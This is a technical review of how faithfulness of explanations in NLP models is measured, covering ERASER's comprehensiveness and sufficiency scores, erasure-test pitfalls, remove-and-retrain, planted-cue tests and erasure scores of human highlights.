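When trained only on labels, the 2016 design selected text that had no measurable overlap with human highlights on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues say that training collapsed on MultiRC and CoS-E because of REINFORCE, the erratic method that trains the design's selector. They give no reason for the zero scores on FEVER, BoolQ and Evidence Inference. Even learning from human highlights didn't help on BoolQ and Evidence Inference.

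On FEVER, the collapse shows only in the overlap score. The version with zero overlap predicts labels about as well as the version trained on human highlights, at 0.718 against 0.719. A zero doesn't show whether the selector kept nothing or kept only words that people hadn't highlighted. The predictor may have judged each claim without evidence, since the claim was part of the model's input, or it may have read the label from a code in the selected words, like the punctuation marks in the beer reviews. On BoolQ the whole model seems to have failed, because an F1 of 0.38 on two labels suggests that it gave nearly every question the same answer.

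The comparison with BERT-to-BERT isn't entirely fair. DeYoung and colleagues ran the 2016 design with GloVe on the three largest collections of text (Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER) because running it with BERT took too much computation. GloVe is an older set of embeddings that represents a word the same way in every context. On the other four datasets, where both designs used BERT, the 2016 design with human highlights predicted the label better every time. DeYoung and colleagues suspect this is because BERT-to-BERT could select only whole sentences. But it selected single tokens on CoS-E and e-SNLI, where it fell furthest behind, so the restriction can't be the main reason there.

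### Attention, gradients and LIME against random scores

To test attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and ranked its input tokens by attention weight, by gradient and by LIME score. The classifier combined BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer, except on the two datasets with the longest texts, where GloVe replaced BERT. They also ranked tokens at random ten times and averaged the results. These are the AUPRC scores for agreement with people, with the best one in bold.

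| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | **0.506** | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | **0.525** | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | **0.417** | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | **0.291** | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | **0.244** | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | **0.606** | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | **0.513** | 0.357 |

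Attention agrees best with people on five of the seven datasets, but on some of these it scores only slightly higher than a random order. On CoS-E, attention scores 0.606, the highest number in the table, but a random order scores 0.594, and gradients and LIME score lower than that. On FEVER, attention scores slightly lower than a random order.

The random score on CoS-E is strangely high. On most of the other datasets it is close to the share of text that people marked, as it should be, but on CoS-E it is about twice that share, which is only about 27%. Short texts raise the random score somewhat, because one lucky guess at the top of a short list has a large effect. That probably explains the smaller excess on e-SNLI but hardly a doubling, and DeYoung and colleagues don't discuss it. Without the random column, a reader would have taken 0.606 for strong agreement.

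The winner is different on the faithfulness scores. Each cell below gives average comprehensiveness (higher is better), then average sufficiency (lower is better).

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
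| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six datasets, and for both measures, it beats random scores on every dataset. Some of this advantage may come from the test, since LIME finds its weights by deleting words and both measures are also calculated by deleting words.

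Attention is much less convincing. Its sufficiency is worse than random on three datasets, equal on FEVER and better on three. It fails most clearly on e-SNLI, where keeping only the words with the most attention lowers the model's confidence by 0.583 on average, compared with 0.487 for random words. This may be because NLI needs words from both sentences, and random words may be spread more evenly across the two than high-attention words. But on the film reviews, attention's sufficiency of 0.097 is nearly as good as LIME's and far better than the random 0.330.

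DeYoung and colleagues take the two tables together as support for the view that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The contrast is largest on Evidence Inference, where attention is far better than chance at finding the passages that experts marked, but removing the text it picks doesn't change the model's confidence. However, that classifier's F1 is only 0.429, and BoolQ's is 0.471, so neither model had learned its task well and there was little reliance on evidence to detect. DeYoung and colleagues also note that the differences between methods are small when a model performs badly. Datasets with competent classifiers are better evidence, such as e-SNLI, where the model's F1 is 0.96. On that dataset, attention agrees with people a little more than chance does, and LIME beats it on all three scores.

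### How researchers use the scores in 2025 and 2026

ERASER's two faithfulness scores have stayed in use longer than the models they were first tested on. Palikhe and colleagues call them "widely adopted" in their 2025 survey. Muscato and colleagues report that studies of explainable hate speech detection commonly follow ERASER's whole scheme, including IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC.

Researchers now apply the scores to much larger models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used them to test a way of making language models more efficient by removing up to 16 of their attention layers. They computed highlights for five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They kept ERASER's averaging formula but changed the steps to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens. Faithfulness often deteriorated as layers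 were removed, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses both scores to compare a new attribution method with older ones on six models, though with only seven prompts.

Other papers reuse ERASER's data more than its scores. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) takes 1,600 of ERASER's film reviews and explains the labels that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gives them. It compares the explanations with the human highlights using AUROC, the chance that a highlighted piece of text scores higher than an unhighlighted one. AUROC is easier to interpret than AUPRC because a random order gets 0.5 on any dataset, but the result still measures only plausibility.

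The definitions of the scores have changed more than their names. Sun computes them from the logarithms of probabilities, so the drops from 0.90 to 0.35 and from 0.90 to 0.80 give scores of 0.94 and 0.12 instead of 0.55 and 0.10, and a score can exceed 1. Sun removes the top one to five tokens from short prompts and the top 1% to 5% from long ones, so none of these tests removes as much as half the text.

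*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. It defines sufficiency as 1 minus the size of the change in probability, so a change of 0.10 gives a score of 0.90. The paper also changes comprehensiveness by masking one feature at a time, because Cedar, the system it evaluates, cites dozens of features for each patient, and deleting them all would leave almost nothing. This is reasonable for patient records, but like leave-one-out, it can miss features that duplicate each other. A separate test that deletes features cumulatively can catch some of these.

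*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which covers cases at the European Court of Human Rights, also treats higher sufficiency as better. It adds a test of how well a classifier predicts outcomes from the highlights alone and from the text without them. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to model-written text. It removes sentences from the prompt and measures how much of the original output remains. In this version, good explanations have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the opposite of ERASER. Readers therefore need to check the formula in a recent paper to know whether a score such as "sufficiency: 0.10" is good.

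Adding the scores together creates another difficulty, because the total can hide differences that ERASER's separate scores were meant to reveal. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports an overall score that adds token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness, then subtracts sufficiency. Suppose one model gets 0.50, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 on these measures, and another gets 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.20. Both total 1.10, but the first model's highlights are more faithful and the second's are more like human ones.

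Small changes to a score can also reverse its results. Muscato and colleagues computed ordinary sufficiency and a "soft" version, which weakens each token in proportion to its importance instead of deleting or keeping it. Among the ten models they list for HateXplain, the one with the worst ordinary sufficiency (0.293) had the best soft sufficiency (0.092), while the one with the best ordinary score (−0.033) had the third-worst soft score (0.334). Shanklin and colleagues, who found the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, also prove that a third measure, *infidelity*, can reverse the ranking given by either. Infidelity tests whether a method's importance scores predict how much the output changes when the input does.

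*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) objects that a raw score doesn't show whether a highlight beats random tokens. ERASER did include scores for random tokens, but only as averages over a dataset, and later users of the formulas can leave them out. *ICE* builds the comparison into the test by drawing, for each text, 50 random sets of tokens of the same size as the highlight. It then reports the *win rate*, the share of these sets that the highlight beats. Basu and Chakraborty tested highlights from attention and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets. When they deleted the unmarked words, the highlights lost to random tokens more often than they won in 18 of 56 cases.

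Basu and Chakraborty also compared the two approaches on 120 combinations of model, task and score, this time for steps in a model's written reasoning instead of words in a text. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the ERASER-style score was favourable while the win rate was not. In one case, removing the chosen steps from a Llama model's reasoning on commonsense questions gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but the steps beat only 19% of random choices. The score was high because removing almost any steps ruined the answer. The rate of disagreement depends on the pass marks they chose, 0.5 for the ERASER-style score and 55% for the win rate. ERASER itself has no pass mark, and none of its own baselines reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.5. However, the Llama example doesn't depend on the pass marks, and neither does attention's result on e-SNLI, where random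 words had already done better than attention in 2019.

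## Problems with erasing words, and tests with planted cues

Erasure tests, including ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are based on the assumption that removing the words a model relied on changes its prediction. But a model can rely on a word and still make the same prediction without it, because other words carry the same evidence. A prediction can also change just because the text has gaps, whichever words are missing.

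### Redundant evidence

Suppose a review uses "great" twice, and a highlight marks only the first one. These are invented probabilities for the label "positive".

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 |
| Without the first "great" | 0.93 |
| Without either "great" | 0.55 |
| Only the first "great" | 0.92 |

The highlight's comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, close to the 0 that a word with no influence would get. Marking both copies raises it to 0.40. The low score correctly reflects that the highlight leaves out half of the evidence, but it doesn't mean that the model ignored the marked word. Sufficiency is 0.03, which is very good, but the unmarked "great" would have scored just as well.

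Leave-one-out would even rank a word like "script" above both copies if deleting it lowered the probability by 0.04. ERASER's longer highlights solve the problem only if the attribution method ranks both copies near the top.

### Text unlike anything in training

A classifier learns from whole reviews, so its training doesn't determine how it should handle a review with missing words. Suppose deleting two highlighted words lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.50, which gives a comprehensiveness score of 0.45. If deleting two unimportant words from the same review lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, then a drop of 0.25 occurs even when the missing words don't matter.

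Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of intact photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant value. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information remained, but the original classifier couldn't use it. The gap may be smaller for text, which is less repetitive than a photograph, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

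Hooker and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy could come from the damage to the input or from the loss of information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this argument strong enough. They say the cause is clear for a particular trained model, because replacing the words changed its output. They object that the size of the change depends on things unrelated to what the model learned.

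Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test the word "horrendous", an experimenter replaces it with BERT's mask token, a symbol for a missing word. The input is then only the mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training. Suppose two copies of the model start from different random values, and both give "horrendous" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If one copy gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the comprehensiveness of "horrendous" is 0.48 in the first copy and 0.08 in the second. The score here mostly reflects chance, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned about "horrendous".

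### Predictions that survive on a few odd words

A model's prediction can also stay the same when a person would expect it to change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the least important word from an input, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. If importance scores work as people assume, the remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

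They tried this on reading comprehension, NLI and questions about images, shortening only the question or the hypothesis and leaving the paragraph, premise or image intact. In one paragraph, Nikola Tesla uses John Jacob Astor's money for his experiments in Colorado Springs. They shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the right answer. Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so "did" would get a sufficiency score of −0.13, better than the score for highlighting the entire question. In an NLI example, they shortened a hypothesis about two men dancing on the street to "dancing". The model still predicted "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

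The average shortened input had 2.27 words in reading comprehension, 1.50 in NLI and 2.30 in image questions. Feng and colleagues then gave crowdworkers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the crowdworkers were right, or their F1 score for reading comprehension. The last column is for a repaired version of each model.

| Task | Full text | Shortened text | Shortened text after the repair |
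|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| NLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| NLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| NLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People's scores fell by almost 49 points on both reading comprehension and entailment, but by less than three on neutral pairs, which they had already found hard. When workers chose between a shortened text and one with the same number of words kept at random, they split almost evenly.

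Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense, but that can't be the whole explanation. A second model with a different design made the same prediction on their shortened NLI examples 81.3% of the time. The two models would hardly agree that often if each were reacting to gaps at random, so both had probably learned some of the same patterns from the data. In the reading task, the model may have needed little more than the paragraph. The deletions would then be evidence of how the model works, but "did" would still be a poor answer to the question of why it chose Colorado Springs.

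Their repair trains the model further on normal and shortened examples together. The model still learns the right label for normal examples, but for shortened ones it learns to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, but the average shortened question in reading comprehension grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

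### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method ranks the parts of every training and test input. The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value and trains new models on the altered data. If the method found the important parts, these models should be much less accurate than models trained after random removal.

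An artificial dataset shows why the retraining matters. Each item had 16 numbers, and only four of them carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed numbers in that order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 useless numbers, 75% of the total, were gone. In their tests on photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, although some methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

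ROAR measures how much a new model can still learn from the data without the marked parts. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that this is more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a measurement of one particular model. Suppose a classifier has learned a bad cue, the name "Seagal", and an attribution method correctly marks it. ROAR removes the name and trains a new classifier, which can learn from "horrendous" instead. Accuracy barely falls, so a faithful highlight gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original and that accuracy may stay high until every redundant copy of the evidence is gone.

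Removal can also create new evidence. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels. The same could happen with text if a method tended to mark the end of negative reviews and the beginning of positive ones, much as the selectors described earlier could signal a label through their choice of words. A version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) for a 2026 workshop reports another problem with the test, a persistent "blurriness bias" in its scores.

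### Training on text with gaps

Hase and colleagues use the same model for predictions and explanations, but train it on incomplete texts as well as full ones. They add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens missing at random, and keep the original label. This can have a similar effect to Feng and colleagues' repair, which teaches the model to be unsure about fragments, although keeping the label seems to contradict that repair. A fragment such as "the film" will occur with both labels, so the model's best prediction is a probability of about 0.50 for each, while "horrendous" will nearly always occur with "negative".

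The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from test inputs, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The table shows the effect on ERASER-style scores for SNLI. The Anchors method searches for words that almost always preserve the prediction. "Random search" tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score.

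| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Anchors | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Random search | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary model, but LIME does better once the model has been trained on text with gaps. The unfamiliar inputs therefore affected which method seemed better, as well as the size of the scores.

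Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. On an ordinary model this is a reason for suspicion, because a search that tries enough fragments of a sentence will eventually find one that keeps the model confident, such as "did". Hase and colleagues recommend a more efficient search of this kind, but only for models trained on text with gaps.

Their scores describe how a model trained on text fragments uses the words in its input. That is fine if people will use that same model. But the scores can't validate highlights from an ordinary model already in use, because the extra training may have changed what the model relies on.

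### Filling gaps and masking softly

Another way to avoid holes is to fill them. A language model such as BERT proposes words for each gap, and the experimenter averages the classifier's predictions, weighted by how likely each proposal is. For "The film was horrendous", suppose BERT fills the gap with "great" (probability 0.5), "awful" (0.3) or "fine" (0.2), and the classifier gives the three versions probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.30 for "negative":

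0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.36

If the original sentence gets 0.97, the drop is 0.61, which measures how much "horrendous" adds to what the rest of the text already suggests. In "I walked out because the film was horrendous", BERT would probably fill the gap with other harsh words, so the average would stay high and "horrendous" would look unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. Filling gaps therefore avoids giving the classifier unfamiliar text, but it can still underrate words whose meaning the rest of the sentence implies.

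Hase and colleagues compared gap filling with four simpler ways of removing tokens, using ten models each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For ordinary models, the best methods were using the mask token and making the attention layers skip the missing positions. Gap filling was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. Setting a token's embedding to zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, and deleting tokens, as ERASER does, was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method. The comparison puts gap filling at a disadvantage, because a wrong guess adds misleading words while the other methods only remove words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found similar sufficiency scores for deletion and masking on four small models, so the choice may affect average scores less than these differences in accuracy suggest.

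*Soft masking*, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, keeps or masks each token at random, with odds that depend on its importance score, instead of making a sharp cut between marked and unmarked words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version in which a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the sufficiency test and a 20% chance in the comprehensiveness test. If the token doesn't stay, zeros replace its embedding. Each test compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after masking.

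This gives an advantage to methods that give high scores. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.3, the first keeps about 60 words of a 100-word prompt in the sufficiency test and the second about 30. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 average 0.41. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and the ranking of the words doesn't change.

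Soft masking tests whether a method's scores work as probabilities for keeping words. This helps compare methods, but it doesn't show a reader who sees five marked words whether those five are right. Soft masking was also meant to keep inputs closer to normal text, but a prompt with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike normal text, and zeros were among the worse replacements in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

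### Planting a cue

Even with all these repairs, researchers still infer which words mattered from changes in the output. They can check a highlight directly if they decide in advance what the model will rely on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a sentence about a film that includes the word "eastwood". One attribution method gives that word the highest score, another gives it a middling score, and two more give it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to actors' names can't tell from these scores whether it does.

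In their test, Bastings and colleagues train a classifier on a normal dataset plus extra examples with planted tokens, which make the dataset 20% larger. The tokens are new symbols that occur nowhere else, and they alone determine the label of the extra examples. In the simplest case, one symbol means "positive" and another means "negative". In the *token in context* case, a symbol determines the label only if a second symbol is also present. In the *ordered pair* case, both symbols are present and their order determines the label. For these two-token cues, the researchers also put single symbols into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the classifier can't rely on one symbol alone.

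Before testing any highlights, the researchers checked that the classifiers used the cue. On test sets where every example had a planted cue, classifiers trained on data with the cues were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, so nothing else in those examples could have indicated the label. Any faithful ranking of the tokens should therefore put the planted ones first.

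The table shows what share of each method's top one or two tokens were planted, for long film reviews. In the two-token cases, a score of 0.50 can mean that the method found one token of each pair and missed the other. "Gradient size" is the square root of the sum of the squared values in a token's gradient.

| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
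| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The simplest method works best for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. Small changes in settings also make a large difference. The integrated gradients in the BERT row use the mask token as their baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the score for a single planted token falls from 0.99 to 0.59, and with BERT's padding token it falls to 0.28. Averaging the values in a token's gradient instead of taking its size lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.41. Hase and colleagues added up these values,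 which gives the same ranking as averaging them, and this may well be why they found that plain gradients did much worse than their other methods.

### From planted tokens to natural cues

A method that finds one kind of planted cue may miss another. Gradient times input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but only 35% of the token-in-context cues, and with BERT it missed many of the single-token cues too. Natural shortcuts often involve several words. Bastings and colleagues mention film-review classifiers that learn to ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means little without the words that follow.

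A planted symbol is also easier to find than most natural cues because it has one meaning and no other cues compete with it. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in GPT-2's training data were more like natural cues. When a positive review contained a misleading name, the model was still right about half the time, presumably because of other words. In such a review, the name and a word such as "enjoyable" may both have influenced the result, and nobody knows which should rank first.

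For these reasons, failing the test is more informative than passing it. There is little reason to trust a method with subtler cues if it misses a token that entirely determines the label, while finding the token shows only that the method can handle an easy case in that kind of model. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels and used one training run per result, and they warn that larger models may behave differently. In Sun's test on language models, where the correct answer was also known, integrated gradients were of little use.

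*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead trains models on data in which neither particular words nor their positions should indicate the label. If an attribution method still tends to score certain words or the beginning of a text higher, the bias probably comes from the method, since the model had no such pattern to learn.

### Whether the measures agree

Shanklin and colleagues construct a small example in which three measures of faithfulness each rank a different highlight highest. A model gives a four-word text a probability of 1.00. Deleting only the first word lowers this by 0.60, only the second by 0.15, only the third by 0.10, and only the fourth by 0.05. Deleting or keeping pairs of words has the following effects.

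| Marked words | Drop when they are missing (comprehensiveness) | Drop when only they remain (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Second and third | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Third and fourth | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Importance scores that exactly match the effects of the four single deletions are perfect on infidelity. The highlight they produce, the first and second words, is the worst of the three on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third and fourth words do best on comprehensiveness, and the second and third do best on sufficiency. This happens partly because either of the last two words can largely replace the other, so the model's score barely falls unless both are deleted, when it loses nearly all its value.

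Shanklin and colleagues sort eight common measures into three families. The first tests whether importance scores predict changes in the output, the second whether the output depends on the marked words, and the third whether the marked words are enough to produce the output or the other words can change without affecting it. They consider it a mistake to look for the most accurate measure, because the measures test different claims. Their argument is convincing for the constructed example, where every number is exact. In real tests, gaps in the text and random differences between models can add errors.

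*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several measures along with their disagreements. It cites Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that popular measures correlate only weakly and that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. Newer results for large language models are also mixed. Huang and Chan tested Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and report strong results for their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, on the comprehensiveness version of soft masking, but no method was best overall on the sufficiency version.

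In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test the measures themselves against known answers. They edit language models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and check whether a measure identifies the faithful one. On fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions, every measure they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. The explanations were written in sentences, which can't be tested simply by deleting the relevant words and rerunning the model, so the result doesn't directly apply to ERASER's scores.

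## Whether the words people mark are the words models use

Researchers often grade a model's highlights against human ones. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran erasure tests on the human highlights in six datasets and found that the highlights often score badly.

### Erasure tests on human highlights

Four of the datasets are also in ERASER: the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The fifth, WikiAttack, contains Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. Annotators had highlighted the attacks in 1,049 of these comments. The sixth, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), contains short snippets from film reviews. People had rated the sentiment of every phrase in the snippets but had not highlighted any text, so Carton and colleagues derived highlights from the phrases with the strongest ratings.

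They trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), LSTMs and RoBERTa. They also changed ERASER's scores so that both run from 0 to 1 and higher is always better:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlight alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the highlight))

As in ERASER, p is the probability of the label that the model predicts from the full text.

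The same human highlights got very different scores from different models. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. This is probably partly because the simpler models were less confident. On SST, logistic regression often gave its predicted label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, and a probability of 0.60 can fall by only 0.10 before it reaches an even split. Comprehensiveness showed the opposite pattern, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low scores for the simplest models. Scores also kept changing during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of one model can give the same highlights different scores.

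For RoBERTa, e-SNLI had the most comprehensive highlights. The film reviews came second, although their annotators never had to mark all the evidence.

The scores also varied by label. In WikiAttack, annotators marked about 35% of the words in attacks but less than 5% in other comments, which contain no attack to mark. These nearly empty highlights had higher sufficiency than the highlights of attacks, and very low comprehensiveness. In e-SNLI, annotators marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs, where they could mark only the hypothesis. Sufficiency differed clearly between the three labels, but comprehensiveness was fairly similar. In FEVER, the highlights were about equally long for both labels, but deleting evidence that refuted a claim changed the prediction more than deleting evidence that supported one.

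### Comparing a highlight with no text at all

A nearly empty highlight can seem sufficient because of what the model predicts by default. If a classifier answers "no attack" when it receives no text, it needs no evidence for that answer. Carton and colleagues therefore measure the *null difference*, which is how much the probability falls when the whole text is missing:

D = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty input))

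An empty highlight has a sufficiency of S₀ = 1 − D. The normalised score places a highlight's sufficiency S on a scale where an empty highlight gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

If d is the fall in probability when only the highlight remains, then S = 1 − d, and the formula simplifies to 1 − d/D. Normalised comprehensiveness is the ordinary score divided by D. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1.

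The table applies this to two invented comments and one classifier, which gives "no attack" a probability of 0.93 when it receives no text.

| | Attack | Not an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the full text | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| From the highlight alone | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Without the highlight | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| From an empty input | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Sufficiency | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.80 | 0.20 |
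| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Before normalisation, the highlight for the harmless comment seems more sufficient. Afterwards it scores far lower, because it adds almost nothing to the classifier's default answer. The real WikiAttack scores changed in the same way. In FEVER, the difference in comprehensiveness between the two labels mostly disappeared, so it seems to have come from RoBERTa's default answer rather than the highlights. The difference remained in the film reviews and MultiRC. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa had also learned to favour "neutral", although the three labels are equally common, so a neutral highlight can look sufficient without containing much evidence.

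Normalisation works poorly when D is small. If the harmless comment's highlight gave a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.94, its normalised sufficiency would rise from 0.20 to 0.60. Carton and colleagues saw a related effect with logistic regression on SST, where low confidence made D small and the normalised scores very high. The baseline also has the same weakness as other erasure tests, because an empty input is unlike anything in training.

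### Whether the highlight, the model or the test is at fault

Carton and colleagues give four examples in which the scores are extreme for different reasons.

| Text | What the person marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, with a passage about the album | Evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Abusive comment with two attacks | Only one attack | 1.0 | 0.001 |
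| "A man sits on a couch…" and "The man is laying down on the couch" | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

In the album example, the highlight is at fault because it omits something that both the model and a reader need. The abusive comment is a real case of redundant evidence, because the annotator missed another attack that the model could still use after the marked one was removed.

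The couch example is harder to interpret. Carton and colleagues consider the highlight sufficient and say the model failed to learn that sitting conflicts with lying down. But a comprehensiveness of 0.999 means the prediction collapsed without the two highlighted words, so the model did depend on them. It may have needed the other words to establish that both sentences describe the same man, or it may have reacted to the strange input "sits laying". We can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks knowledge or the test is flawed. In the last example, a highlight with no words in it scores high because of the model's default answer.

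Sufficiency measures confidence, so Carton and colleagues also checked whether RoBERTa's answers were still right when it read only the human highlights. Accuracy clearly fell on e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, but rose on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85, presumably because the deleted sentences had been a distraction. The researchers then trained new models on highlights alone, which removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. This improved accuracy on four of the six datasets, and on three of those the new models also did better than models that read the full text.

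This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models on highlights, but the e-SNLI result may be misleading. Annotators could not mark words in the premise for neutral pairs, and had to mark at least one for entailment and contradiction pairs. The experiment kept the separator between premise and hypothesis, so a model trained on highlights could learn to predict "neutral" whenever the premise was empty, without using the meaning of the marked words.

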